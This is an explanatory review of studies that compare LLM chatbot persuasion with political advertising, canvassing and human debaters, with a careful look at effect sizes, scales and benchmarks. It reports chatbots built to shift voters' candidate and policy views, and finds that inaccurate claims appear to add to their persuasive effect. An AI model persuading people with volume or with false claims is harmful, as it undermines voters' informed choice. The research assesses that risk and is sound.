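# How chatbot persuasion compares with political advertising and canvassing

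## The claim that chatbots persuade more than campaign ads

Political campaigns have long tried to change how people vote through advertising, now online as well as on television, and through canvassing, which means talking to voters at the door or by phone. Chatbots offer a third way. A chatbot built on a large language model, as ChatGPT is, can hold a written conversation with a voter, answer objections and argue for a candidate, and it can do so with many voters at once. Political scientists tend to think that hardly anything changes how people vote, so it would matter a good deal if chatbots did.

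The best-known evidence that chatbots persuade more than campaign ads comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a paper by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025. They ran experiments around three national elections and one state ballot measure, and reported effects on candidate preference "larger than typically observed from traditional video advertisements" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*). David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, was more cautious in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, calling the American result "not a huge effect" but "substantially bigger than what you would expect" from video or campaign ads.

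Myers and Rosenbluth's New York Times report, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, described a brief conversation with a chatbot as roughly four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections. The figure comes from the study, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. It depends on which voters are counted, and it relies on a comparison with ads that the study's participants did not see.

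### How the experiment worked

The American part took place in late August and early September 2024, with 2,306 US citizens, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The researchers recruited paid participants on online gig-work platforms. Each person rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and said how likely they were to vote. They also wrote out the reasons for their preference, which the researchers gave to the chatbot, as Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* explains. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a bot arguing for Harris or one arguing for Trump.

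The conversations lasted about six minutes. They consisted of three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that Nature published alongside the paper. Some dealt with the candidates' policies and others with their personalities. The bots ran on commercially available models and had two goals. The first was to raise support for their candidate, and the second was to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's supporters less likely. Their instructions were to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to begin by acknowledging the other person's views. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that it was meant to persuade them. They gave their ratings again right after the conversation and more than a month later.

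Random assignment makes the results credible. The people assigned to each of the two bots were alike on average beforehand, so a gap between the groups afterwards must come from the conversations. Random assignment also meant that the experiment pushed people in both directions, so that it would not shift opinion overall in a live election.

### The results

According to Vargiu and Nai's summary, a conversation in the United States raised average support for the bot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on the 100-point scale. Opponents of that candidate moved more than existing supporters, who moved only slightly. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Cornell's own account of the research, reported that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

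Accounts differ on how far the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters. Czarnek told Science in Poland 2.3 points, while Waldron gives 1.51, both smaller than the shift among Trump voters. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the larger shift for Harris voters and the smaller one for Trump voters, which is almost certainly a mistake. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality, and the bots had little effect on how likely people were to vote.

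Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland. They recruited 1,530 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election, with bots arguing for the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. They also recruited 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the presidential election that May, with bots arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The shift was about 10 points, which Rand called "a shockingly large effect to me". That figure covers only opposition voters, so it should be compared with the American figure of 3.9 for Trump voters, not the 2 to 3 for everyone.

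Rand told 404 Media that the effect was so much larger in Canada than in the US because Americans already knew both candidates well and had heard most of the arguments, whereas a Canadian campaign barely starts until shortly before the vote. Another of the team's results fits this explanation. When the researchers stopped the bots from citing facts and data, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. If the bots persuade mainly by telling people things they didn't know, they should have less effect on people who have already heard the arguments. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how familiar the candidates were, so it remains a guess.

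The largest shifts came from the smallest study, in which about 500 people talked to a bot about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian magazine reports an average change of roughly 10 to 14 points among participants, regardless of their starting view. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that support rose by nearly 15 points among initial sceptics when the bot argued for the measure. Few people have a party loyalty on psychedelics, which probably made participants easier to persuade.

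About a third of the American effect remained a month later. Rand told the news agency AFP, in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), that any evidence of effects persisting for a month is comparatively rare in social science. Vargiu and Nai took the result as an answer to critics who would dismiss the first shift as volatile, which seems fair. Still, a third of the 3.9-point effect is 1.3 points, and a third of the all-voter effect is at most one point. The fourfold comparison with advertising uses the ratings people gave minutes after the chat. Comparing the effects after a month would require knowing how much of an ad's effect remains by then too.

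### Where the advertising figure comes from

Lin and colleagues compared their results with ad effects from earlier experiments rather than showing ads themselves. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, describe this benchmark as indirect and doubt how far it generalises, since participants and settings differ between studies and the ad effect may not carry over. In their own experiment, some people watched a campaign-style video and others talked to a chatbot, so the comparison did not depend on ad effects from other studies.

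Waldron's "roughly four times" may be too high. It compares the chatbot's 3.9-point effect among Trump voters with the effect of ads that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, which implies that those ads moved people by about one point. If that one point is an average over all viewers, supporters and opponents together, it should be compared with the chatbot's effect on everyone, which was 2 to 3 points. The chatbot would then be two or three times as persuasive, and the ratio of four would come partly from comparing opponents with the whole electorate. Vargiu and Nai make a safer comparison, between the 2 to 3 points and the average ad effect that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck published in 2020, and conclude only that the chatbot's effect is larger.

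The subject of the message matters as much as the audience. According to Smithsonian magazine, professionally produced video ads typically shift opinion on policy issues by about 4.5 points, several times their effect for presidential candidates. The psychedelics result is again two to three times as large as that 4.5-point shift. Dividing the 14 points from Massachusetts by the one point for presidential ads would give a meaningless ratio of fourteen, because it compares a policy issue with a candidate race. Comparing the 10 points in Canada and Poland with that one point would also be meaningless, since the ads ran in American presidential races.

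A six-minute conversation also lasts six to twelve times as long as the videos that Chen and colleagues used, which run for 30 to 60 seconds. This doesn't undermine the comparison if the question is how a completed conversation affects the person who has it. But some of the advantage may come from holding someone's attention for longer, which a chatbot does well only when the person stays.

These are reasons to distrust the exact multiple. The finding that chatbots persuade more than ads looks sounder, because a gap of this size appears for both candidates and a ballot measure, each compared with its own benchmark. Sacha Altay, a psychologist at the University of Zurich who was not involved in the research, thought the effects were much bigger than those of classic campaigns and closer to those of experts talking to people one on one.

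### What a point on the scale means

None of the figures so far is a share of votes. An invented example shows the difference. Five voters must choose between two candidates, Green and Brown. Each gives a rating from 0 (certain of Brown) to 100 (certain of Green) and will vote for Green if the rating is above 50. All five talk to Green's chatbot, while a control group of five voters with the same starting ratings talks to a chatbot about cooking.

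| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, both groups | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 44 |
| After Green's chatbot | 18 | 28 | 34 | 70 | 90 | 48 |
| After the cooking chat | 11 | 22 | 32 | 70 | 90 | 45 |

The average treatment effect is the average difference the message makes compared with the control group, which here is 48 minus 45, or 3 scale points. Measuring from the starting average of 44 would include a point that the cooking group also gained. Among the three Brown supporters alone, the effect is 5 points, because the two Green supporters never moved. A published figure can therefore depend on whether it covers everyone or only initial opponents. The effect on the election is zero, since Green has two votes out of five in every row.

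Now suppose that voter 3 had started at 48 and the chatbot moved only this voter, to 52. The average rises by less than one scale point, but Green's share of the vote rises by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. A shift on the scale can therefore produce no change in votes or a large one, depending on how many people are near the middle.

Researchers' wording makes it easy to confuse movement on a rating scale with the share of people who change sides. Czarnek described the American shifts as "percentage points". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for changes in average agreement on a 0–100 scale, measured against a control group that chatted about something non-political. The paper also reports conversions separately, which is more informative about votes. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48%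 supported it after talking to the AI.

According to Rand, about 1 in 25 respondents in the United States and roughly 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland switched in the Nature study when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. Some people change their answer when asked twice, even without persuasion, just as the cooking group's ratings drifted, so a count of switchers measures persuasion only after subtracting the switching in a comparison group. Science News emphasized that the chatbots seldom moved people far enough to change how they planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist at Purdue University, told the magazine that the bot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate but does not change your view of your own. Rand added that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

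All of Lin and colleagues' studies are survey experiments, in which recruited participants are randomly assigned a message or some alternative and answer questions immediately afterward. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which real voters a campaign will contact in ordinary life and measure the outcome later, sometimes much later. Survey experiments usually involve forced exposure, meaning that participants have to watch the ad or hold the conversation as part of the task. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) therefore argues that persuasion in the real world also depends on securing exposure in the first place, a cost that evaluations often ignore. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, expects it to be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside an experiment.

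In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that laboratory experiments probably understate chatbots' effects, because people use these systems continually in ordinary life and may trust them more when they are built into a search engine or messaging app. He may be right about people who use such tools every day, but an experiment based on a single six-minute conversation with a chatbot that openly argues for one side cannot settle the question.

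Forced exposure is a smaller problem for comparing chatbots with ads than for forecasting an election, because Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also showed their ads to survey participants. Vargiu and Nai also cite Kalla and Broockman's work for the estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Subtracting that estimate from a chatbot's 3.9 scale points is meaningless, because the estimate is in votes and the work behind it rests largely on field experiments rather than survey experiments.

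## What ads and canvassing do to voters' choices

Political scientists usually find that ordinary campaigning has almost no effect on how people vote in general elections, a result they call minimal effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) provides the main evidence. It pools 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns and adds nine original canvassing studies.

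### Field experiments on campaign contact

The earlier studies covered mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, television and online ads. In each, a real campaign chose whom to contact and what to tell them. Some researchers compared official results in precincts (the small areas in which officials count votes) that the campaign had contacted with results in precincts it had not. Others surveyed individual voters afterwards. When a survey lacked a question on vote choice, Kalla and Broockman used the closest substitute, such as a rating of the candidate. Where possible, they estimated the effect on people the campaign had reached, so unanswered doors do not explain the small average effects.

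The pooled effect of contact within two months of a general election was 0.13 percentage points on vote choice, or about one changed vote for every 800 people contacted. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points. The top of that range would mean about one changed vote for every 175 people contacted. The studies that used official precinct results instead of surveys found an average effect of −0.02 points.

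Earlier evidence on personal conversations was poor. Eight studies found an average effect of −2 points, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out a positive effect. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran experiments with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO union federation, during its 2015 and 2016 campaigns. The organisation first enrolled voters in an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on those voters' doors and delivered either the campaign's message or an unrelated one. Everyone who came to the door received an invitation to a follow-up survey.

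These visits resembled the chatbot conversations in that the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then argued from the candidates' records on that issue. Yet the experiments that measured outcomes in the last two months before the 2016 election showed no effect on average. Combining old and new evidence on personal contact in the last two months before an election gives an average effect of 0.58 percentage points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

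Bad canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two percentage points, more than such visits usually achieve. The two sides' efforts cannot have cancelled each other out either, because an opponent would have had to know which voters were in the control group to answer the message only where canvassers had delivered it.

Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the average effect in general elections is zero. That summary is fair but slightly too strong, because the confidence interval for personal contact includes effects of more than one extra vote per hundred conversations, which would be valuable to a campaign in a close race. They also acknowledge that campaigns may find more persuasive methods, so their average does not rule out chatbots being one.

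### When campaigns do change votes

Timing makes a difference. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the effect immediately, it averaged 2.13 points. Kalla and Broockman call this clearly positive, although the interval, from −0.20 to 4.45, just includes zero. When researchers measured the effect of early contact later, it averaged −0.59 points, with an interval from −2.52 to 1.35.

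In Ohio, canvassing in late August and early September 2016 immediately raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the effect was gone by election day. The same canvassing closer to the election had no effect, even at first. Television ads for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas raised his support by about 5 points, but that gain disappeared within a week.

Lin and colleagues ran their American chatbot experiment at almost the same point in the 2024 campaign as the Ohio canvassing in 2016, and they also surveyed people immediately afterward. Their result should therefore be compared with these early, immediate effects rather than with the election-day average. The Ohio canvassers discussed the presidential race in the same conversations, but even at first they shifted it by only about half a point.

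Campaigns have also persuaded voters close to an election when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would object to it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, explaining that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters moved votes by 3.9 points. Few campaigns can copy this, since most voters do not answer surveys.

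Working America used experiments to find persuadable voters. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. The evidence for that gain is weaker than for the main result because it comes from comparing changes over time among voters the canvassers had not chosen at random. In their longer paper, they warn that the successes close to election day could be flukes.

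The results differ for ballot measures and primaries. The average effect was 3.23 points for ballot measures, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. For primaries it was 4.51 points, which Kalla and Broockman describe as significant even though the interval, from −1.40 to 10.42, includes zero. Their own canvassing experiment in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor found a gain of about 11 points.

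They attribute this pattern to party cues, the party labels that help voters choose. A campaign can persuade people by giving them new information or by making them think more about something they already know. Neither has much effect near a general election, because voters have already heard what they care to remember from the news, and most can tell from the party label which candidate they will agree with. Voters don't have party labels to guide them in a primary or on a ballot measure.

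The North Carolina visits in 2016 fit this account well. Canvassers argued in person about the presidential and Senate races, with no effect. They only left flyers about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race, but support for their candidate there rose by roughly 9 points.

Rand explains the small American chatbot effect in much the same way, saying that voters had already heard most of the arguments. The Canadian and Polish results are harder to reconcile with Kalla and Broockman's account. Chatbots in those countries moved opposition voters by about 10 points in the last week or two before an election, when, by their account, persuasion should fail even at first. But the field experiments all took place in the United States, and party loyalty may be weaker elsewhere.

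### Survey experiments on campaign ads

Of the 29 estimates behind the 0.13 figure, only two concern television and two concern online ads. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge this gap, which matters because campaigns spend the most on television. Most of the studies also measured the effect of one more contact, not of a whole campaign.

Survey experiments provide much more evidence on ads. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, the polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, 34,000 people in all. The researchers picked prominent ads from that week and randomly assigned people to watch one or two of them, or a car insurance ad as a placebo. Participants then rated the candidates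 on a scale from 1 to 5 and said how they intended to vote.

In the 59 experiments, an ad moved favorability by an average of 0.049 scale points in the direction its makers wanted. This effect is small but distinguishable from zero, because its standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, was 0.020. Vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7, so the data are compatible with no effect.

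Coppock and colleagues also looked for ads or audiences with much larger effects, which a low average might hide. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and people in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere. The estimated standard deviation of different ads' effects on vote choice was 2 percentage points, which is large compared with the average but still makes an effect much above 5 points unlikely.

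*Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight mistakes in the paper, but the corrections don't change these averages or the paper's conclusions. One of them lowers the largest positive effect on favorability in any week from more than 0.5 scale points to 0.43.

These experiments offer mixed support for the idea that party cues and timing explain minimal effects. Effects on vote choice seemed to shrink as the election approached. But general election ads moved favorability slightly more than primary ads, the opposite of what we would expect if party cues limited persuasion, though the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is a weak test because a representative sample of Americans includes many people who could not vote in the primary in question.

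Campaigns' own tests suggest that ads have larger effects in less prominent races. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning groups paid the technology company Swayable to test their videos in survey experiments, where a comparison group watched a public service announcement instead. Its archive of 146 experiments covers more than 600 ads. People rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate on a 100-point scale, and the average ad moved their ratings by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. In other races, the average effect was 1.2 points in 2020 and 2.3 in 2018. The archive contains all the relevant tests, so selective publication cannot have inflated these averages.

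Swayable's tests also show that ads commonly do 50% better or worse than average. Tone, messenger and content did not reliably predict which ads would do well, so a campaign has to test them to find out. Campaigns that test can run their better ads, so comparing a chatbot with the average ad somewhat favors the chatbot.

### Online ads in real campaigns

Online ads have also had little measurable effect on real votes. For *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) worked with a Democratic-leaning group that advertised on Facebook and Instagram before the 2018 congressional elections in Florida. They randomly chose which ZIP codes would receive the group's gun control ads and then compared official precinct results. The ads changed the Democratic vote share by −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85.

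Combining this result with three earlier experiments, including one in Berlin, gave an average effect of 0.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 either way. That suggests a small positive effect, although none of the four experiments found a statistically significant effect on its own. In Florida, roughly ten people skipped the ad after three seconds for each one who watched it to the end. People can't skip the ad in an experiment with forced exposure.

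Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*. For the last six weeks of the campaign, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of a randomly chosen group with other ads. Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout or on how people rated the candidates, and no detectable effect on vote choice after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

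This experiment covers a whole campaign's ads on a platform, which studies of one extra ad cannot do. But it is a weaker test of persuasion than it looks, because only 26% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw were meant to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and people mostly saw ads from their own side.

The estimate is also consistent with an effect large enough to decide a close election. Seeing all the Facebook ads added about 2 net votes per 100 people for their own party's candidate, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. Switching from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.

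### Deep canvassing

Persuasion usually fades, and the best-known exception is deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal experiences with voters. It is a tempting comparison for chatbots because it also relies on conversation. Kalla and Broockman cite their 2016 experiment, *Durably reducing transphobia*, as a case of unusually rapid change. A single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

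The experiment is good evidence that a conversation can have lasting effects. But it concerned prejudice and support for a law against discrimination, not the choice of a candidate, so it cannot serve as the benchmark for a bot that argues for Harris or Trump. When the same researchers studied ordinary canvassing for candidates, they found no average effect.

### Putting the effects on one scale

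The ad and chatbot results use different scales, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. The ads' shift of 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is four units wide, equals about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. The American chatbots moved participants as a whole by 2 to 3 points, roughly twice as much.

In the supplement to their paper, Lin and colleagues report that the share of people who said they would vote for the bot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris bot and by 1.4 after one with the pro-Trump bot. That is two to three times the ads' effect of 0.7 percentage points on vote choice. Dividing the earlier figure of 2 to 3 scale points by 0.7 gives three to four times, close to the "roughly four times" in the news reports, but this is a weaker comparison because it divides points on a scale by a share of votes.

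Even this comparison is imperfect, because the American experiment had no neutral control group, so the people who talked to one bot have to be compared with those who talked to the other. The two groups differed by 3.1 percentage points in voting for Harris and 2.2 in voting for Trump, but each gap combines the effects of two bots pushing voters in opposite directions. If each bot accounts for half of the gap, its effect is between 1.1 and 1.5 points, or about twice that of an ad.

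Swayable's figure of 0.8 points for presidential ads may be the closest match to the original 2 to 3 points, since both come from 100-point scales about voting for a candidate. It implies a ratio of about three, so the ratios for everyone all fall between two and four.

The conversion of the 0.049 figure has several weaknesses:

- It treats each step on the five-point scale as worth 25 points, although someone who would move 10 points on a finer scale may not change their answer at all.
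- Favorability concerns one candidate at a time. A voter can warm to Harris without cooling towards Trump, whereas on the chatbot study's scale any movement towards one is movement away from the other.
- The ad effect itself is uncertain. Its standard error allows anything from about 0.2 to 2.2 points in 100, so the true ratio could be close to one or above ten.

The field experiments don't provide a meaningful ratio. Dividing 2 or 3 points by 0.13 gives a figure between 15 and 23, but the true effect behind the 0.13 estimate may well be zero or negative. Lin and colleagues tested their chatbots under conditions in which ads and canvassing often have effects too, so their experiments do not show whether a chatbot would have an effect above zero on election day.

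### Choosing the benchmark by type of election

The Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelics needs a different benchmark from the presidential ones, as the figures for each type of contest show.

| Type of contest | Chatbot, right after the conversation | Ads, right after viewing | Campaign contact in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2 to 3 scale points | 1.2 scale points on favorability; 0.7 percentage points on vote choice | 0.13 percentage points (all general elections, contact in the last two months) |
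| Ballot measure | 10 to 14 scale points | about 4.5 points (policy issues in general) | 3.2 percentage points |

The figure from field studies of ballot measures does not depend on a few exceptional campaigns. Kalla and Broockman's data include mailings about twelve measures, and ten of them shifted the vote by 1.6 to 2.8 points. One canvassing campaign about collective bargaining shifted it by 6.5 points.

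Ads and ordinary campaign contact also persuade voters far more when there is no party label to follow, so the chatbot's much larger effect on voters' choices about psychedelics than about Harris and Trump is weak evidence that chatbots are unusually persuasive.

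## Experiments that test chatbots against ads and human persuaders

The ratios so far all compare a chatbot's effect in one study with an ad's effect in another. The evidence is stronger when researchers randomly assign people in the same study to a chatbot or to an ad or human persuader, because both groups come from the same pool of people and answer the same question at the same time.

Chen and colleagues objected to the indirect benchmark on these grounds, and their own research shows how misleading it can be. In March and August 2025, they tested the same 43-second ad, which argued that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the reduced tuition that state colleges offer residents. Both times, they recruited participants from Prolific, a platform for paid research, and asked the same question. The ad raised support for the policy by 19.1 percentage points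 in March but only 13.5 in August, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 points in both months. Comparing the August chatbots with the March ad would have shown a difference of only 1.2 points, but the difference among August participants was 6.8 points.

### Chatbots against campaign ads

The March test comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which reports two experiments. In the earlier experiment, in December 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a three-minute video about the tuition policy, or discuss the policy by text with a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the policy video, a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Afterwards, people rated three statements about immigrants and college costs on five-point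 scales. The chatbot moved the average rating by 0.363 scale points and the policy video by 0.349, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The video was a demanding comparison. The researchers chose it because it had worked unusually well in earlier research, and it ran much longer than a campaign ad. For the March experiment, with 5,267 people, they switched to real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also added two issues, transgender people's use of restrooms and a $15 federal minimum wage, which the messages opposed.

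Averaged over the three issues, the ads and the chatbot raised support by almost exactly the same amount. On the full five-point scale, the ads were slightly ahead, by 0.059 points, and that lead is unlikely to be due to chance. It came mostly from the ad on transgender rights, which clearly beat the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues ran their larger test in August 2025, with 12,988 people and four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4. This time the chatbots were more persuasive. The figures below show the percentage-point increase in the share of people who agreed with the message.

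| Issue and date | Chatbot | Ad | Source of the ad figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, March 2025 | 20.3 | 19.1 | Same experiment |
| Minimum wage, March 2025 | 12.5 | 9.7 | Same experiment |
| Transgender rights, March 2025 | 6.0 | 9.8 | Same experiment |
| Immigration, August 2025 | 20.3 | 13.5 | Same experiment |
| Minimum wage, August 2025 | 13.6 | 5.9 | March experiment, reweighted |

All four models beat the immigration ad, with effects between 18.8 and 22.4 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the new models have surpassed campaign ads, which the older ones had only matched. The immigration results support the first part of that claim better than the second. The chatbots' effect on the share of supporters was no larger in August than in March; the gap opened because the ad did worse. On the full five-point scale, the chatbots' effect rose from 0.476 to 0.569 scale points,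 but the ad's fell by about as much, from 0.510 to 0.415. It is unclear why the same ad lost so much of its effect. The August participants already favoured the policy more, but that should have reduced the chatbots' effect too.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker still. Because of a technical fault, participants in August saw a blank page instead of the ad, so Chen and colleagues counted them in the control group and used the ad's effect from March. They then reweighted the March results, giving more weight to participants who resembled the August ones in age, politics and other characteristics. This lowered the ad's effect from 9.7 points to 5.9 and doubled the chatbots' lead.

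The adjustment is reasonable, since the August participants held more liberal views and an ad against a higher minimum wage might persuade them less. But it can correct only for differences the researchers measured. The adjusted estimate's standard error is also half that of the original, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise, so the 5.9 is probably less certain than it appears.

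In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on another 6,157 people. They left out the ad because, in their view, older models had already beaten it. The chatbots always argued against the participant's existing opinion, so their effects of roughly 12 to 19 points are not comparable with those of an ad shown to both supporters and opponents.

The direct evidence that chatbots beat ads therefore comes from two comparisons, a randomized one on immigration and another that relies on a figure from a different study. The randomized comparison tested only one ad. In Swayable's archive of campaign tests, ads commonly did 50% better or worse than average, and an ad 50% better than this one would have matched the chatbots. Even taken at face value, 20.3 for the chatbots against 13.5 for the ad makes the chatbots one and a half times as persuasive, well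 short of the fourfold advantage in the news reports.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

The evidence comparing chatbots with human persuaders is broader. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026, with nearly 19,000 text conversations in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a human. That probably mattered little, because in the December 2024 experiment the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a teacher called Nicole.

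Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who could persuade better than the AI. They held a four-round persuasion tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later attended two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

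| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with a non-political chat (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI was more persuasive than every human group, and the researchers found no individual who reliably did better than it. The AI won over 48% of the people who had initially opposed a position, compared with between 24% and 34% for humans.

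The canvassers are the most relevant group for a comparison with campaigning. They came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and were paid £140 an hour. The AI outperformed them by 5.9 scale points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

But the canvassers had to type, so they could not use their voice or face, or respond to the other person's expression. The software also stopped them from pasting in prepared answers or starting a message while they waited for a reply, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge may have slowed them down. The tournament's best performers, who were members of the public, did about as well as the canvassers, so the canvassers' experience of thousands of conversations seems to have helped them little in text chat.

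The result is therefore good evidence about campaigns that text voters, where an AI could replace the person typing. It is much weaker evidence about doorstep canvassing, because nobody in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments met a canvasser in person. They point out, however, that earlier studies found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, which suggests that a face and a voice may add less than expected.

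In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus they had earned. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £824,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so they were used to this work, though not to doing it by text. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was 14.7 pence larger partly because it persuaded more people to give and partly because donors gave more.

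This makes it harder to argue that AI only changes the answers people give in surveys. But giving up part of a £1 bonus costs little, and AI does not always affect such decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, but neither conversation changed how much they gave. Each group had only about 150 people, and the AI was advising rather than raising money, which may explain the different result.

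### Whether chatbots win by saying more

Chatbots use far more words than ads. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 43-second ad contains little more than 100 words, while the chatbots in the August 2025 experiment wrote a median of 614. The March chatbot, which only tied with the ads, wrote 281. The researchers had instructed the December version to keep each reply to 60 words or fewer, and they used similar instructions in March.

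The chatbots became more persuasive than the ads after they began writing twice as much, but the models and instructions had also changed. The extra words added little persuasive effect. On both immigration and the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect on the five-point scale grew by about a fifth, and their effect on the share of supporters barely grew. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because in March the ads were about as persuasive as the conversations, even though the conversations contained more words.

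Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether longer, faster replies explained the AI's lead over human persuaders. Their AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers made one version of the AI write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 scale points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. People talked to the slower AI for as many turns as before, so the lead did not disappear because they left early.

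The number of factual claims fell too, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human groups and AI versions, those that made more checkable claims persuaded more. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the AI had no clear advantage over humans. Accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than all claims did, which suggests that false ones helped too. People also rated the slower AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

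This is strong evidence that the AI is more persuasive than people who are typing because it can write more in the same time. It is less conclusive about the effect of the claims themselves, because the restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims at once. A long reply that arrives instantly may also leave the reader less time to think of objections. The slower AI still moved people by nearly 10 scale points, about as much as the coached debaters did.

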